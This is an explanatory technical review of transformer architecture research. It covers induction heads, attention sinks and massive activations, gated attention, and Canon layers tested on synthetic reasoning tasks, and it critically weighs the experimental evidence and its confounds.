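Suppose the query at the second "Mrs" scores 10 against the original key for "Mrs" and 0 against every other key. A standard head would attend to the earlier "Mrs". If σ(α) = 0.1, the new score for "Dursley" is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the score for the earlier "Mrs" is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The head now attends to "Dursley" and can copy it without help from an earlier layer.

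If induction heads drive in-context learning, the jump should now occur in one-layer models, and it might come earlier in deeper ones. If they are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without smeared keys. Olsson and colleagues show only one training run at each of these two sizes, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models.

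The one-layer result shows that access to the previous token was what these models lacked. It doesn't show that they used this access for induction, since smeared keys let a head use the previous token for any purpose. Switching off individual heads in trained models gives better evidence on that point. In small attention-only models, such tests suggested that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

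### When the change also affects training

A modified component may also improve a model because it is easier to train, rather than for the proposed reason. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extended smeared keys by mixing each token's value, as well as its key, with the previous token's. On random sequences with repeated patterns, one layer of this kind learned induction perfectly, and much faster than two standard layers. The change did not help models memorise fixed sequences of three tokens. This fits the explanation, because memorising them doesn't require finding an earlier pattern in the text.

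Xu and colleagues also trained language models with 2.9 billion parameters. The modified model averaged 38.6 on a set of benchmarks and the standard one 36.5, which they take as indirect evidence that induction matters for language modelling. But when they trained smaller models with a very high learning rate (the size of each training step), the standard version broke down with all five random seeds, while the modified version kept learning every time. They suggest that mixing keys and values makes training smoother, and that this partly explains the modified model's lead at 2.9 billion parameters, where they also used a high learning rate.

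The benchmark gain could therefore come from either better induction or easier training. A more informative test would check whether the gain is concentrated on tokens that complete an earlier pattern. The same doubt applies to Olsson and colleagues' two-layer models, which would have developed in-context learning anyway and only did so sooner. The doubt is weaker for their one-layer models, because the standard version never developed much in-context learning. Claims about other layers that mix neighbouring tokens, such as Canon layers, need the same caution.

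Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the incentive to copy without changing the architecture. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but excluded from the loss every token that it could predict by repeating an earlier pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, which might have harmed the model whichever tokens they chose, so they also trained a control model that excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 93.7% with normal training, 93.5% in the control and 13.3% in the model with no incentive to copy. The drop therefore came from which tokens they excluded rather than how many.

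### How much induction heads explain

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. After seeing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", a model might complete "Egypt" with "Cairo", an answer it can't copy from the prompt. On 34 tasks of this kind, Şahin and colleagues' model with reduced copying averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When the researchers excluded prompts from which a model could copy the right answer, the model with reduced copying scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Yet the score of the model with reduced copying on Olsson and colleagues' measure got worse during training. That measure seems to reflect mainly copying, so an experiment that relies on it can't show that induction heads drive other kinds of in-context learning.

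Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a similar conclusion by switching off heads in 12 trained models. Performance on tasks learned from examples depended mostly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. Switching off induction heads also hurt performance, but some of those heads also behaved like function-vector heads. When they left the strongest function-vector heads on, switching off induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as switching off random heads. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so induction might still help models learn them. But function-vector heads also developed in Şahin and colleagues' model with reduced copying, which makes it less likely that induction is essential for learning them.

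In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) made induction heads more active by adding repeated random snippets to the training text while keeping total compute fixed. This did not consistently improve learning from examples. Switching off the strongest induction heads did the most relative damage in models trained only on natural text, so a mechanism can become more active without the model depending on it more.

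Induction heads remain a good explanation of how standard transformers continue repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching them off reduced two smaller models to chance on synthetic sequences, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. But a model can also copy by other means. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which have a separate component for copying, copied better than standard models despite having only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models.

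## Changing one component of a language model

Attention sinks usually appear together with massive activations, which are values in a few channels of the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In a typical language model, massive activations occur in the middle layers and only for a few tokens, most often the first token of the text. These tokens tend to be the attention sinks as well. Massive activations make it hard to run a model with low-precision numbers, because a range wide enough to include them leaves few distinct levels for representing all the other values.

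This overlap suggests that massive activations cause sinks, but both could also have a common cause. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how the two are connected in trained models. They then retrained a 7-billion-parameter language model many times, changing one setting at a time.

### How extreme values can produce a sink

Sun and colleagues examined seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and feed-forward. Its massive activations appear at block 4, a feed-forward block, and disappear at block 62, where another feed-forward block adds values of similar size and opposite sign. The residual stream carries them through the blocks in between because those blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels.

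The feed-forward block in these models, called SwiGLU, multiplies two weighted sums of the same input. It computes W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. For the tokens in question, SiLU changes its input very little, so each output is roughly a quadratic function of h. In the channels with massive activations, a single direction dominates this function, and the output is approximately

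λ(s · h)² = λd cos²θ.

Here s is a fixed unit vector, θ is the angle between s and h, λ is a large number set by the weights, and d is the number of channels. An input with a cosine of 0.9 produces an output 81 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.1. The direction s is nearly the same for all the affected channels, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In every model Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed in first position. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through almost the same map.

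Normalization then makes these tokens' vectors nearly identical. Before each block, the model divides a token's vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of channels. If d is 4,096, for example, one token might have values of 2,000 and 1,000 in two channels, another might have 1,600 and 800 in the same two, and both might have about 1 in every other channel. After normalization, both have 57.2 and 28.6 in those two channels and less than 0.04 in the others, so any differences in the other channels almost disappear. The tokens' keys are also nearly identical from one text to the next, so an attention head can learn queries that score highly against that one key.

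There is less evidence for this last step. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the queries and keys in one head with a sink and one without, but t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the link more directly in a partly trained model, Pythia-410M. Switching off any one of the three main channels lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while switching off all three lowered it by 0.08. This suggests that the sink in that model depends partly on the three channels together. Because the test only ablated activations, it can't show whether a model trained without massive activations would still develop sinks.

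### The retrained ablations

The baseline is a Llama-style model. Sun and colleagues say they trained it on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, come to 10 billion. For each version of the model, they report the perplexity, the sink ratio and the largest activation. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads that have a sink, meaning that some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

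| Part changed | Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalization | Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization | Sandwich, input normalization for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization | DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward block | Two layers with GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
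| Feed-forward block | One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Feed-forward block | More attention instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Head dimension (baseline 128) | 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Head dimension | 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| Head dimension | 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension | 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Gate on attention output | One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on attention output | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
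| Gate on attention output | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate on attention output | One per channel, same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Positions counted in the loss (baseline 1–4,096) | 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second normalization after each block, which limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. It cut the largest activation by a factor of seven and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that sinks don't require massive activations, but on its own it is weaker evidence than it seems, because normalization depends on a value's size relative to the other channels. If the other 4,095 channels are about 1, a single value of 520 still accounts for 98.5% of the vector's squared length. The sandwich model could therefore still produce nearly constant vectors the same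 way the baseline does.

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with γ tanh(αx) + β, where α, γ and β are learned, and applies it to each channel separately. Massive activations therefore can't produce constant vectors by shrinking the values in other channels. Yet 61.0% of heads had a sink, which was still the first token. This refutes the hypothesis that sinks need massive activations, although Sun and colleagues don't identify how the DynamicTanh model forms its sinks.

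SwiGLU isn't necessary for either phenomenon, since both appeared with every alternative tested, even when attention replaced the feed-forward blocks entirely. The GeLU block, an older design that doesn't multiply two weighted sums, produced almost the same largest activation as SwiGLU. With linear or attention blocks, the extreme values were smaller and built up over several layers. The quadratic formula describes how Llama models produce massive activations, but other designs can produce them in other ways.

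Sun and colleagues also expected sinks to depend on head size, since a head with few dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key separate from the others. The sink ratio rose steadily with head dimension. But all these versions had 32 heads, so the ones with smaller heads also had less total attention capacity, and they predicted text less well. The researchers then held total capacity constant by adding heads as head size shrank. The sink ratio was 41.1% with 128 heads of dimension 32, compared with 27.9% for 32 heads of the same size. With 512 heads of dimension 8, it was 11.0%. Very small heads seem to prevent sinks, but for medium-sized heads much of the apparent effect comes from total capacity.

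A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's vector, so a head can output almost nothing by closing its gate. If sinks serve the same purpose, adding gates should make them unnecessary. Sinks nearly disappeared when each channel or head had its own gate. The sink ratio was still 42.2% when the gate had the same learned values for every input, so the extra multiplication can't be the reason they disappeared. The ratio was 31.2% when all heads shared a single gate, as one would expect if different heads have to switch off at different tokens.

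Changing which positions count in the loss separated large activations from attention sinks in the opposite direction. When the model had to predict only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens before them, the largest activation grew tenfold while the sink ratio fell to 13.0%. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text, a tendency that comes from training on short contexts. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict anything at those positions. Measuring sinks at the trained positions would be a fairer test.

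### Training settings as a confound

Sun and colleagues also varied the training settings of the unmodified architecture, and the results complicate every comparison above.

| Training setting changed | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁴, weight decay 0.1) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
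| Learning rate 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Changing only the learning rate moved the sink ratio from 18.6% to 51.5%. Removing weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, more than tripled the largest activation. A new component can change which learning rate works best, so two architectures trained with identical settings may differ partly because those settings suit one better than the other.

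Sun and colleagues suggest that a higher sink ratio indicates that training went better. This holds for most settings, but keeping the learning rate high throughout gave worse perplexity and more sinks. It also does not hold across architectures. The model with linear feed-forward blocks had the worst perplexity of all and a sink ratio of 58.9%, while the gated model predicted well with hardly any sinks.

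The range of results across training settings still gives a rough baseline for judging the architectural changes. The largest activation never fell below 1,447 in the unmodified architecture, so the values of 520 or less with sandwich normalization, DynamicTanh and input-dependent gates are probably effects of the design. The sink ratios of 4.5% and 6.4% with gates probably are too. DynamicTanh's sink ratio of 61.0%, however, is within the range that training settings can produce. It shows that sinks survive without normalization, but not that DynamicTanh encourages them. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

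McClendon and colleagues confirmed the role of weight decay by taking a model with 51 million parameters near the point in training where its activations peaked, then continuing training with and without weight decay. The typical activation kept growing without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also fell.

McClendon and colleagues also trained models with different amounts of weight decay, λ, and found that the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halves the peak. They explain this as a balance between training and weight decay. If training increases the relevant weights with a strength proportional to 1/m, where m is the size of the activation, and weight decay shrinks them with a strength proportional to λm, the two are equal when m is proportional to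 1/√λ. They chose the 1/m term to match the measured peaks, so this explanation describes the result more than it independently predicts it.

Massive activations rise and then decline during training, so a comparison also depends on when training stops. This may be why doubling the training tokens halved the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' model. McClendon and colleagues found no overlap between the top three channels in three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. Because the channels vary with the seed, a design hypothesis can sensibly predict how large massive activations will be, but not which channels they will occur in.

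### Gated attention

The gates that Sun and colleagues tested come from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, who compared more than 30 variants. Their main gate computes

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where Y is the attention output, X the normalized input to the attention block, W a learned matrix and σ the sigmoid function. They tested it on models with 15 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 2.5 billion, trained on 400 billion tokens.

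| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One per channel | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| One per channel, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values instead of the output | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| One per channel, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
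| One per channel, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The 46.7% here is the average share of attention that goes to the first token, whereas Sun and colleagues' 46.0% is a share of heads, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. The similar pattern across gates is not a coincidence. In both studies, sinks nearly vanish only when the gate depends on the current token and differs between heads. Both studies also include designs that shrink massive activations but leave many sinks.

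Sun and colleagues found that gating barely changed perplexity, while Qiu and colleagues saw a clear improvement. Extra parameters can't explain that improvement. Adding attention heads with as many parameters as the per-channel gate (201 million) lowered perplexity only to 5.953, while the per-head gate lowered it much further with 1.6 million extra parameters.

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. Without a gate, a head applies two linear maps in a row, one to compute the values and one to return the result to the residual stream, and these are equivalent to a single, more limited map. A gate puts a nonlinear step between them. It can also close almost completely, and the average gate value in the best model was only 0.116. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 is nonlinear but can't close, so it helps separate these effects. It gave slightly less than half the improvement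 in perplexity and left the sink almost unchanged, so the disappearance of sinks seems to depend on closing the gate.

Their experiments on a smaller, 48-layer model show how much the learning rate can distort such a comparison. At a rate of 0.008, the ungated model had a perplexity of 9.195 and the gated one 7.325. At 0.004, the figures were 7.421 and 7.288. The gate's apparent improvement was therefore 14 times as large at the higher rate. Much of that difference arises because gated models tolerate high learning rates, which is useful but different from predicting text better when each model has a suitable rate. Sandwich normalization also lowered the ungated model's perplexity at the higher rate, to 7.407.

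### Sinks as a way to do nothing

These results fit the explanation behind Ran-Milo's theorem, that a head uses a sink to keep its output small when the input contains nothing relevant to it.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested this explanation by giving heads a more direct way to do nothing. One version adds a term to the softmax, so that the weight from token i to token j becomes

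a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik)),

where s_ij is the usual score and b is a number that each head learns. The weights can now add up to less than one. With three scores of 0 and b = 3, they add up to only 0.13. In a model with 124 million parameters, this change reduced attention to the first position from 6.0% to 0.5%.

Wang also tried a gate that scales each token's value by a number computed from the value itself. This didn't reduce attention to the first position, which was 7.1%. Qiu and colleagues' gate on the values also left much of the sink in place. Such a gate scales a token's value by the same factor whichever later token attends to it, so a head can't use it to switch off for one query and stay active for another.

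The value gate still improved predictions, which Wang attributes to filtering out irrelevant content. With both changes in place, this filtering accounted for 16% of the total improvement in models with 10 million parameters and about half in models with 124 million and 350 million. Studies may therefore have explained the benefits of gating differently because they used models of different sizes.

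Wang trained three copies of each model from different random seeds, which helps show how far to trust small differences. At 350 million parameters, the extra softmax term reduced the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three pairs of runs. In Sun and colleagues' study, the difference between perplexities of 10.1 and 10.0 corresponds to a change in loss of about 0.01. Random variation may be smaller in their much larger models, but single runs aren't enough to establish that removing sinks doesn't increase the loss.

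In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attention sink in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. Some sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual size, so attending to them added almost nothing. Others had values of ordinary size and sent the same information to many tokens, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Replacing a near-zero sink value with an ordinary one disrupted the network's later features, while setting it to exactly zero made little difference. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution, by contrast, changed those features.

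In these networks, gating eliminated the do-nothing sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones. Sink ratios and attention to the first token don't distinguish between the two kinds, so neither measure can show whether a sink that remains in a language model has the same function as before. Fesser and colleagues didn't test language models, where tokens can't attend to later tokens and the balance between the two kinds may differ.

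There are other accounts of what sinks do. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes one in which sinks keep tokens' vectors from mixing so much that they become too similar. The gating results don't rule this out, because a closed gate also limits mixing.

### Newer tests and released models

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, offer an explanation of why gating reduces massive activations as well as sinks. During training, every token that attends to the first token contributes to the gradient for the first token's value. With a gate, this gradient is

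Σ_t a_t1 G_t δ_t,

where a_t1 is the attention from token t to the first token, G_t the gate at token t and δ_t the gradient at the gated output. A nearly closed gate makes a contribution small even if the attention weight is large. Kim and colleagues checked this by holding the attention weights and δ_t fixed and recomputing the sum without the gate, which made the gradient considerably larger.

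This matters for massive activations because normalization divides the gradient that reaches a token by the size of its vector. A large vector therefore protects a sink token from the gradients that accumulate there, and a gate may make that protection unnecessary. McClendon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that supports this idea. Weakening the gradient through the values suppressed massive activations, while sinks remained. When Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with and without gates, attention to the first token fell from 8.4% to 1.3% and the largest activation from 320 to 67. Because both fell together, this comparison can't show which change led to the other.

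Gating had a less clear effect in the models of about a million parameters trained for *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). Average attention to the first token was 31.6% without a gate and 26.1% with one, but three ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference means little. The largest activation was half as large with the gate. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' best model, so the gates had barely learned to close after 1,500 training steps. Sinks can remain this early in training even if the design makes them unnecessary.

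Rizwan and colleagues found a much clearer effect when they changed only the objective. Models trained to predict every token put 31.6% of their attention on the first token, compared with 4.9% for models trained to predict only a final answer. Gates and changes to the softmax can remove sinks under an ordinary objective, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the objective, rather than the architecture, produces the sink. But the result does agree with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks depend on which positions count in the loss. The longest text in these experiments was 768 tokens, although the paper's title suggests longer ones.

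Developers have adopted some of these revisions. According to Su and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss models include the additional softmax term. Wang found that this term absorbs between 34% and 48% of the attention in the 20-billion-parameter version, and that the first token's value keeps an ordinary size. Rizwan and colleagues report that 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use gated attention over the whole context, and the other 69 use a form of attention without softmax. These models also differ from their predecessors in many other ways, so their performance is weak evidence about the effect of gating. Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of its attention sinks.

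## Synthetic tasks that isolate one ability

Differences between retrained language models are often no larger than chance would produce. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in academic research, eight times with different random seeds. Accuracy varied by 2 to 4 percentage points on many benchmarks, and by up to 9 points on one that requires finding facts in documents. Much of this variation remained when the data order stayed the same and only the starting weights differed. If a model with a new layer scores 2 points higher in a single run, the layer may therefore have had no effect.

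Averaging over more runs would reduce this noise, but it can't help if none of the models has the ability being tested. Models of this size scored 30–36% on questions that required combining two facts and had three possible answers, so they were guessing. Perplexity is less noisy, but it averages over everything in a text. Allen-Zhu notes that some models reach a low perplexity early because they memorise quickly, yet do badly at complex reasoning.

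Training a small model on a synthetic task avoids both problems, because the task isolates one skill and its examples can be generated without limit. Two architectures might then score 90% and 5%, a gap that random variation is unlikely to produce. But the result may not carry over to natural text.

### Early recall tasks

The first synthetic tests of this kind mostly measured associative recall. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) gives the example "c 2 a 5 d 1 b 4 a", where the correct output is 5, the number that followed the first "a". In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trace the task to Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. A harder version from 2023 uses about 8,000 different tokens instead of 50 and includes several queries in each sequence.

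Recurrent models read a text one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size memory, called the state. One of them, Mamba, solved the harder version on sequences much longer than its vectors when Okpekpe and Orvieto searched finely over learning rates. In an earlier, coarser search, transformers solved the task in every setting, while recurrent models appeared to need vectors about as long as the sequence. That search could easily have missed Mamba's success, because Mamba scored almost perfectly within a narrow range of learning rates and near zero at most others.

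A model's score on a synthetic task depends on its shape and training settings as well as on the ability the task isolates, so comparing models can mislead even when their parameter counts match. On a test of copying text, a 150-million-parameter Mamba model scored 16% with 24 layers and 100% with 12 wider layers.

### Allen-Zhu's five tasks

Allen-Zhu considers recall and copying too shallow to test deep networks, because small models with few layers can solve them. Allen-Zhu's five replacement tasks require several steps of processing or a large store of knowledge.

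| Task | What the model has to do | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links listed in random order | Reasoning depth |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, in a valid order | Reasoning breadth |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies, each seen 100 times | Knowledge capacity |
| Mano | Calculate with remembered arithmetic tables | Knowledge manipulation |
| Lano | Produce valid sentences of an ambiguous artificial grammar | Hierarchical structure |

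Each Depo example is a set of items arranged in a cycle, such as A → D → B → E → C → A. The model receives the links in random order, such as "B E, C A, D B, A D, E C", followed by a question such as "3 steps from A". The links lead from A to D, then B, then E, so the answer is E. The model has to answer immediately, without writing down D and B first. With one step, the task is ordinary associative recall.

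In Depo1, names have one or two tokens, the largest cycles have 225 to 375 items, and questions involve up to eight steps. In Depo2, names have five to seven tokens drawn from only a few symbols, cycles are smaller, and questions involve up to 16 steps. Training includes questions of every length up to the maximum, so a model can learn short chains before long ones.

All architectures get the same number of training steps, and Allen-Zhu reports the best result from several learning rates. The scores therefore measure how quickly a model learns a skill, so a model that fails might succeed with more training.

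### Canon layers

The tests led Allen-Zhu to the Canon layer, which adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3}.

Here h_t is the vector at position t, and the learned weights w₀ to w₃ are the same at every position but differ between channels. Suppose a channel has the value 4 at the current token and 2, 0 and 1 at the three tokens before it, most recent first. With weights of 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the new value is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0.1 = 5.1. Using the same four weights for every channel can hurt performance, probably because later layers then can't separate the values that came from different tokens.

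A transformer layer has four places for a Canon layer:

- Canon-A acts on the normalized input to attention.
- Canon-B acts on the queries, keys and values.
- Canon-C acts on the normalized input to the feed-forward block.
- Canon-D acts inside the feed-forward block, before the nonlinear function.

Using all four types of Canon layer increases the parameter count of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by about 0.15%. Canon-B resembles smeared keys, but it mixes queries and values across tokens as well as keys, and it reaches three tokens back. Mamba and several other recurrent models already include a similar short convolution.

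Like smeared keys, a Canon layer lets a single attention layer do associative recall, which normally takes two. In one test, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of length 128 to copy 500 tokens. Adding either a Canon layer or a second transformer layer reduced this to 16.

The effect on Depo was much larger. In the eight-step version, the standard transformer scored near zero on four-step questions, while the transformer with all four Canon layers scored above 50% on eight-step questions. On Depo2, the standard transformer failed completely, and the Canon version answered 16-step questions with high accuracy. Allen-Zhu describes this as a 200–400% improvement in reasoning depth, meaning that the new depth is two to four times the old one.

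Other gains were smaller. Knowledge capacity rose by 10–15%, and the transformer could handle Brevo and Mano problems that were about 30% larger. On the largest Brevo problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 45% in an eight-layer transformer, but only from 53% to 65% in a 12-layer one with vectors of the same length.

Canon layers also improved recurrent models. Gated linear attention (GLA), one of the simplest, went from one step to four on Depo. When Allen-Zhu removed the built-in convolution from Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, its performance fell to about the level of GLA without Canon layers. With Canon layers in every model, transformers still reasoned two to four times as deeply as the recurrent models, but the recurrent models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter.

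Canon layers with random, untrained weights also clearly improved transformers, so access to neighbouring tokens seems to matter more than the particular weights.

### How the layers might change what a network learns

The two- to fourfold increase in depth is too large to be explained by saving one attention layer. The benefit also goes beyond joining the tokens of a name at the start of the network, because Allen-Zhu got only a small fraction of the improvement from putting Canon layers in the first block alone. In some experiments, models with and without Canon layers learned one-step questions at almost the same rate but differed greatly on longer chains.

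Allen-Zhu's explanation is that Canon layers help the network learn features in stages. Learning to answer three-step questions doesn't train a network to keep information that only four-step questions need, such as where a token sits in the list. Freezing the old layers and adding new ones on top therefore fails, even though the larger network could represent the solution. The earlier layers have to keep changing while the later ones learn. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier called this backward feature correction.

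In a language model, the missing information may also belong in the vectors of earlier tokens. The training signal then has to pass down through the layers and back to those tokens. Attention can carry it there only after the model has learned where to attend. Canon layers connect nearby tokens directly from the start of training.

This is a claim about how a component changes the representations in other layers, but the evidence consists of accuracies and learning curves. These results fit the explanation, but also the simpler possibility that Canon layers make deep networks easier to train in general. Allen-Zhu mentions preliminary probing of Depo models but leaves it out of the paper. A more direct test would probe the lower layers for the extra information throughout training, with and without Canon layers. If the explanation is right, that information should appear earlier in the Canon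 models, just before they learn the next number of steps.

Allen-Zhu also argues that the gain on Depo2 can't come from simply joining tokens, because each link has 10 to 14 tokens and a Canon layer covers four. But stacked Canon layers cover more. Canon-A and Canon-B cover seven tokens before the first attention step, and all four layers in a block can cover 13. The small effect of using Canon layers only in the first block is better evidence that the gain doesn't come from joining tokens.

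### Testing the layers in larger models

In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested whether the synthetic results hold in ordinary language models. The 64 training runs used models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Allen-Zhu had released the results by December 2025, before finishing the paper.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for the standard transformer and the second for the Canon version. The average covers 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

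| Parameters and training tokens | Benchmark average (%) | MMLU (%) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 / 58.9 | 44.5 / 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 / 58.7 | 45.5 / 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 / 63.8 | 53.2 / 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 / 67.7 | 60.6 / 62.4 | 28% |

"Tokens saved" measures how much earlier the Canon version reached the standard model's final MMLU score. Scores fluctuate during training, so the first crossing could be due to chance. Smoothing the 8-billion-parameter curve changed the estimate only slightly, to between 25.5% and 28.1%. With the slower implementation from Part 4.1, the saving in training time would be about 20%.

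A change to a model can save many training tokens while improving its ability only slightly. Doubling the training tokens of the smallest standard model raised its MMLU score by only one point and left its benchmark average unchanged. When extra training helps so little, matching even a small improvement takes many more tokens.

Besides adding Canon layers, the experiment changed the position encoding. Standard transformers of this type use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention can take distance into account. The Canon version applied RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. In the synthetic tests, this worked better with Canon layers than full RoPE did. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that the larger runs can't separate the effects of the two changes, so the gains of 0.8 to 1.5 points can only be attributed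 to both together.

Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu tried two or three learning rates per model instead of repeating runs with different seeds. It is still fairly clear that the Canon version of the transformer outperforms the standard one. The Canon version had the higher benchmark average in all eight comparisons at equal learning rates, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the comparisons were independent and the change had no effect. Its worst run also beat the best standard run in every setting. But nobody has measured the variation between seeds at this scale, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

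### Do complex recurrent layers mainly mix nearby tokens?

The other 48 runs compared three recurrent models. GLA stores information in a table S, which it updates for each token and reads with a query q:

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t.

The vectors k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, and α_t makes older information fade. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) instead checks what the table already returns for a key and writes only a correction:

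S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ.

Suppose the value 3 is already stored under a key of length one, and a token with the same key brings the value 5. With no fading and β = 1, GLA adds the two values and returns 8 for that key, while GDN returns 5.

Allen-Zhu used improved versions called GLA5 and GDN2, with states the same size as Mamba2's. All three models kept their built-in short convolution, so the comparison shows what Canon layers add at the other three points. The table gives the average over the same 13 benchmarks, without and with those layers.

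| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 58.1 / 58.1 | 62.4 / 63.6 | 67.3 / 67.2 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 / 59.7 | 63.0 / 64.2 | 67.6 / 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 / 59.4 | 63.7 / 64.2 | 68.0 / 68.2 |

Without Canon layers, GDN2 leads GLA5 by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 points at the three sizes. With them, the two are within 0.3 points at every size, and their training losses nearly coincide. Allen-Zhu infers that the more elaborate updates in GDN2 and Mamba2 mainly supply local mixing, which Canon layers provide more directly. These models have no RoPE, so the change in positional encoding can't explain their gains from Canon layers.

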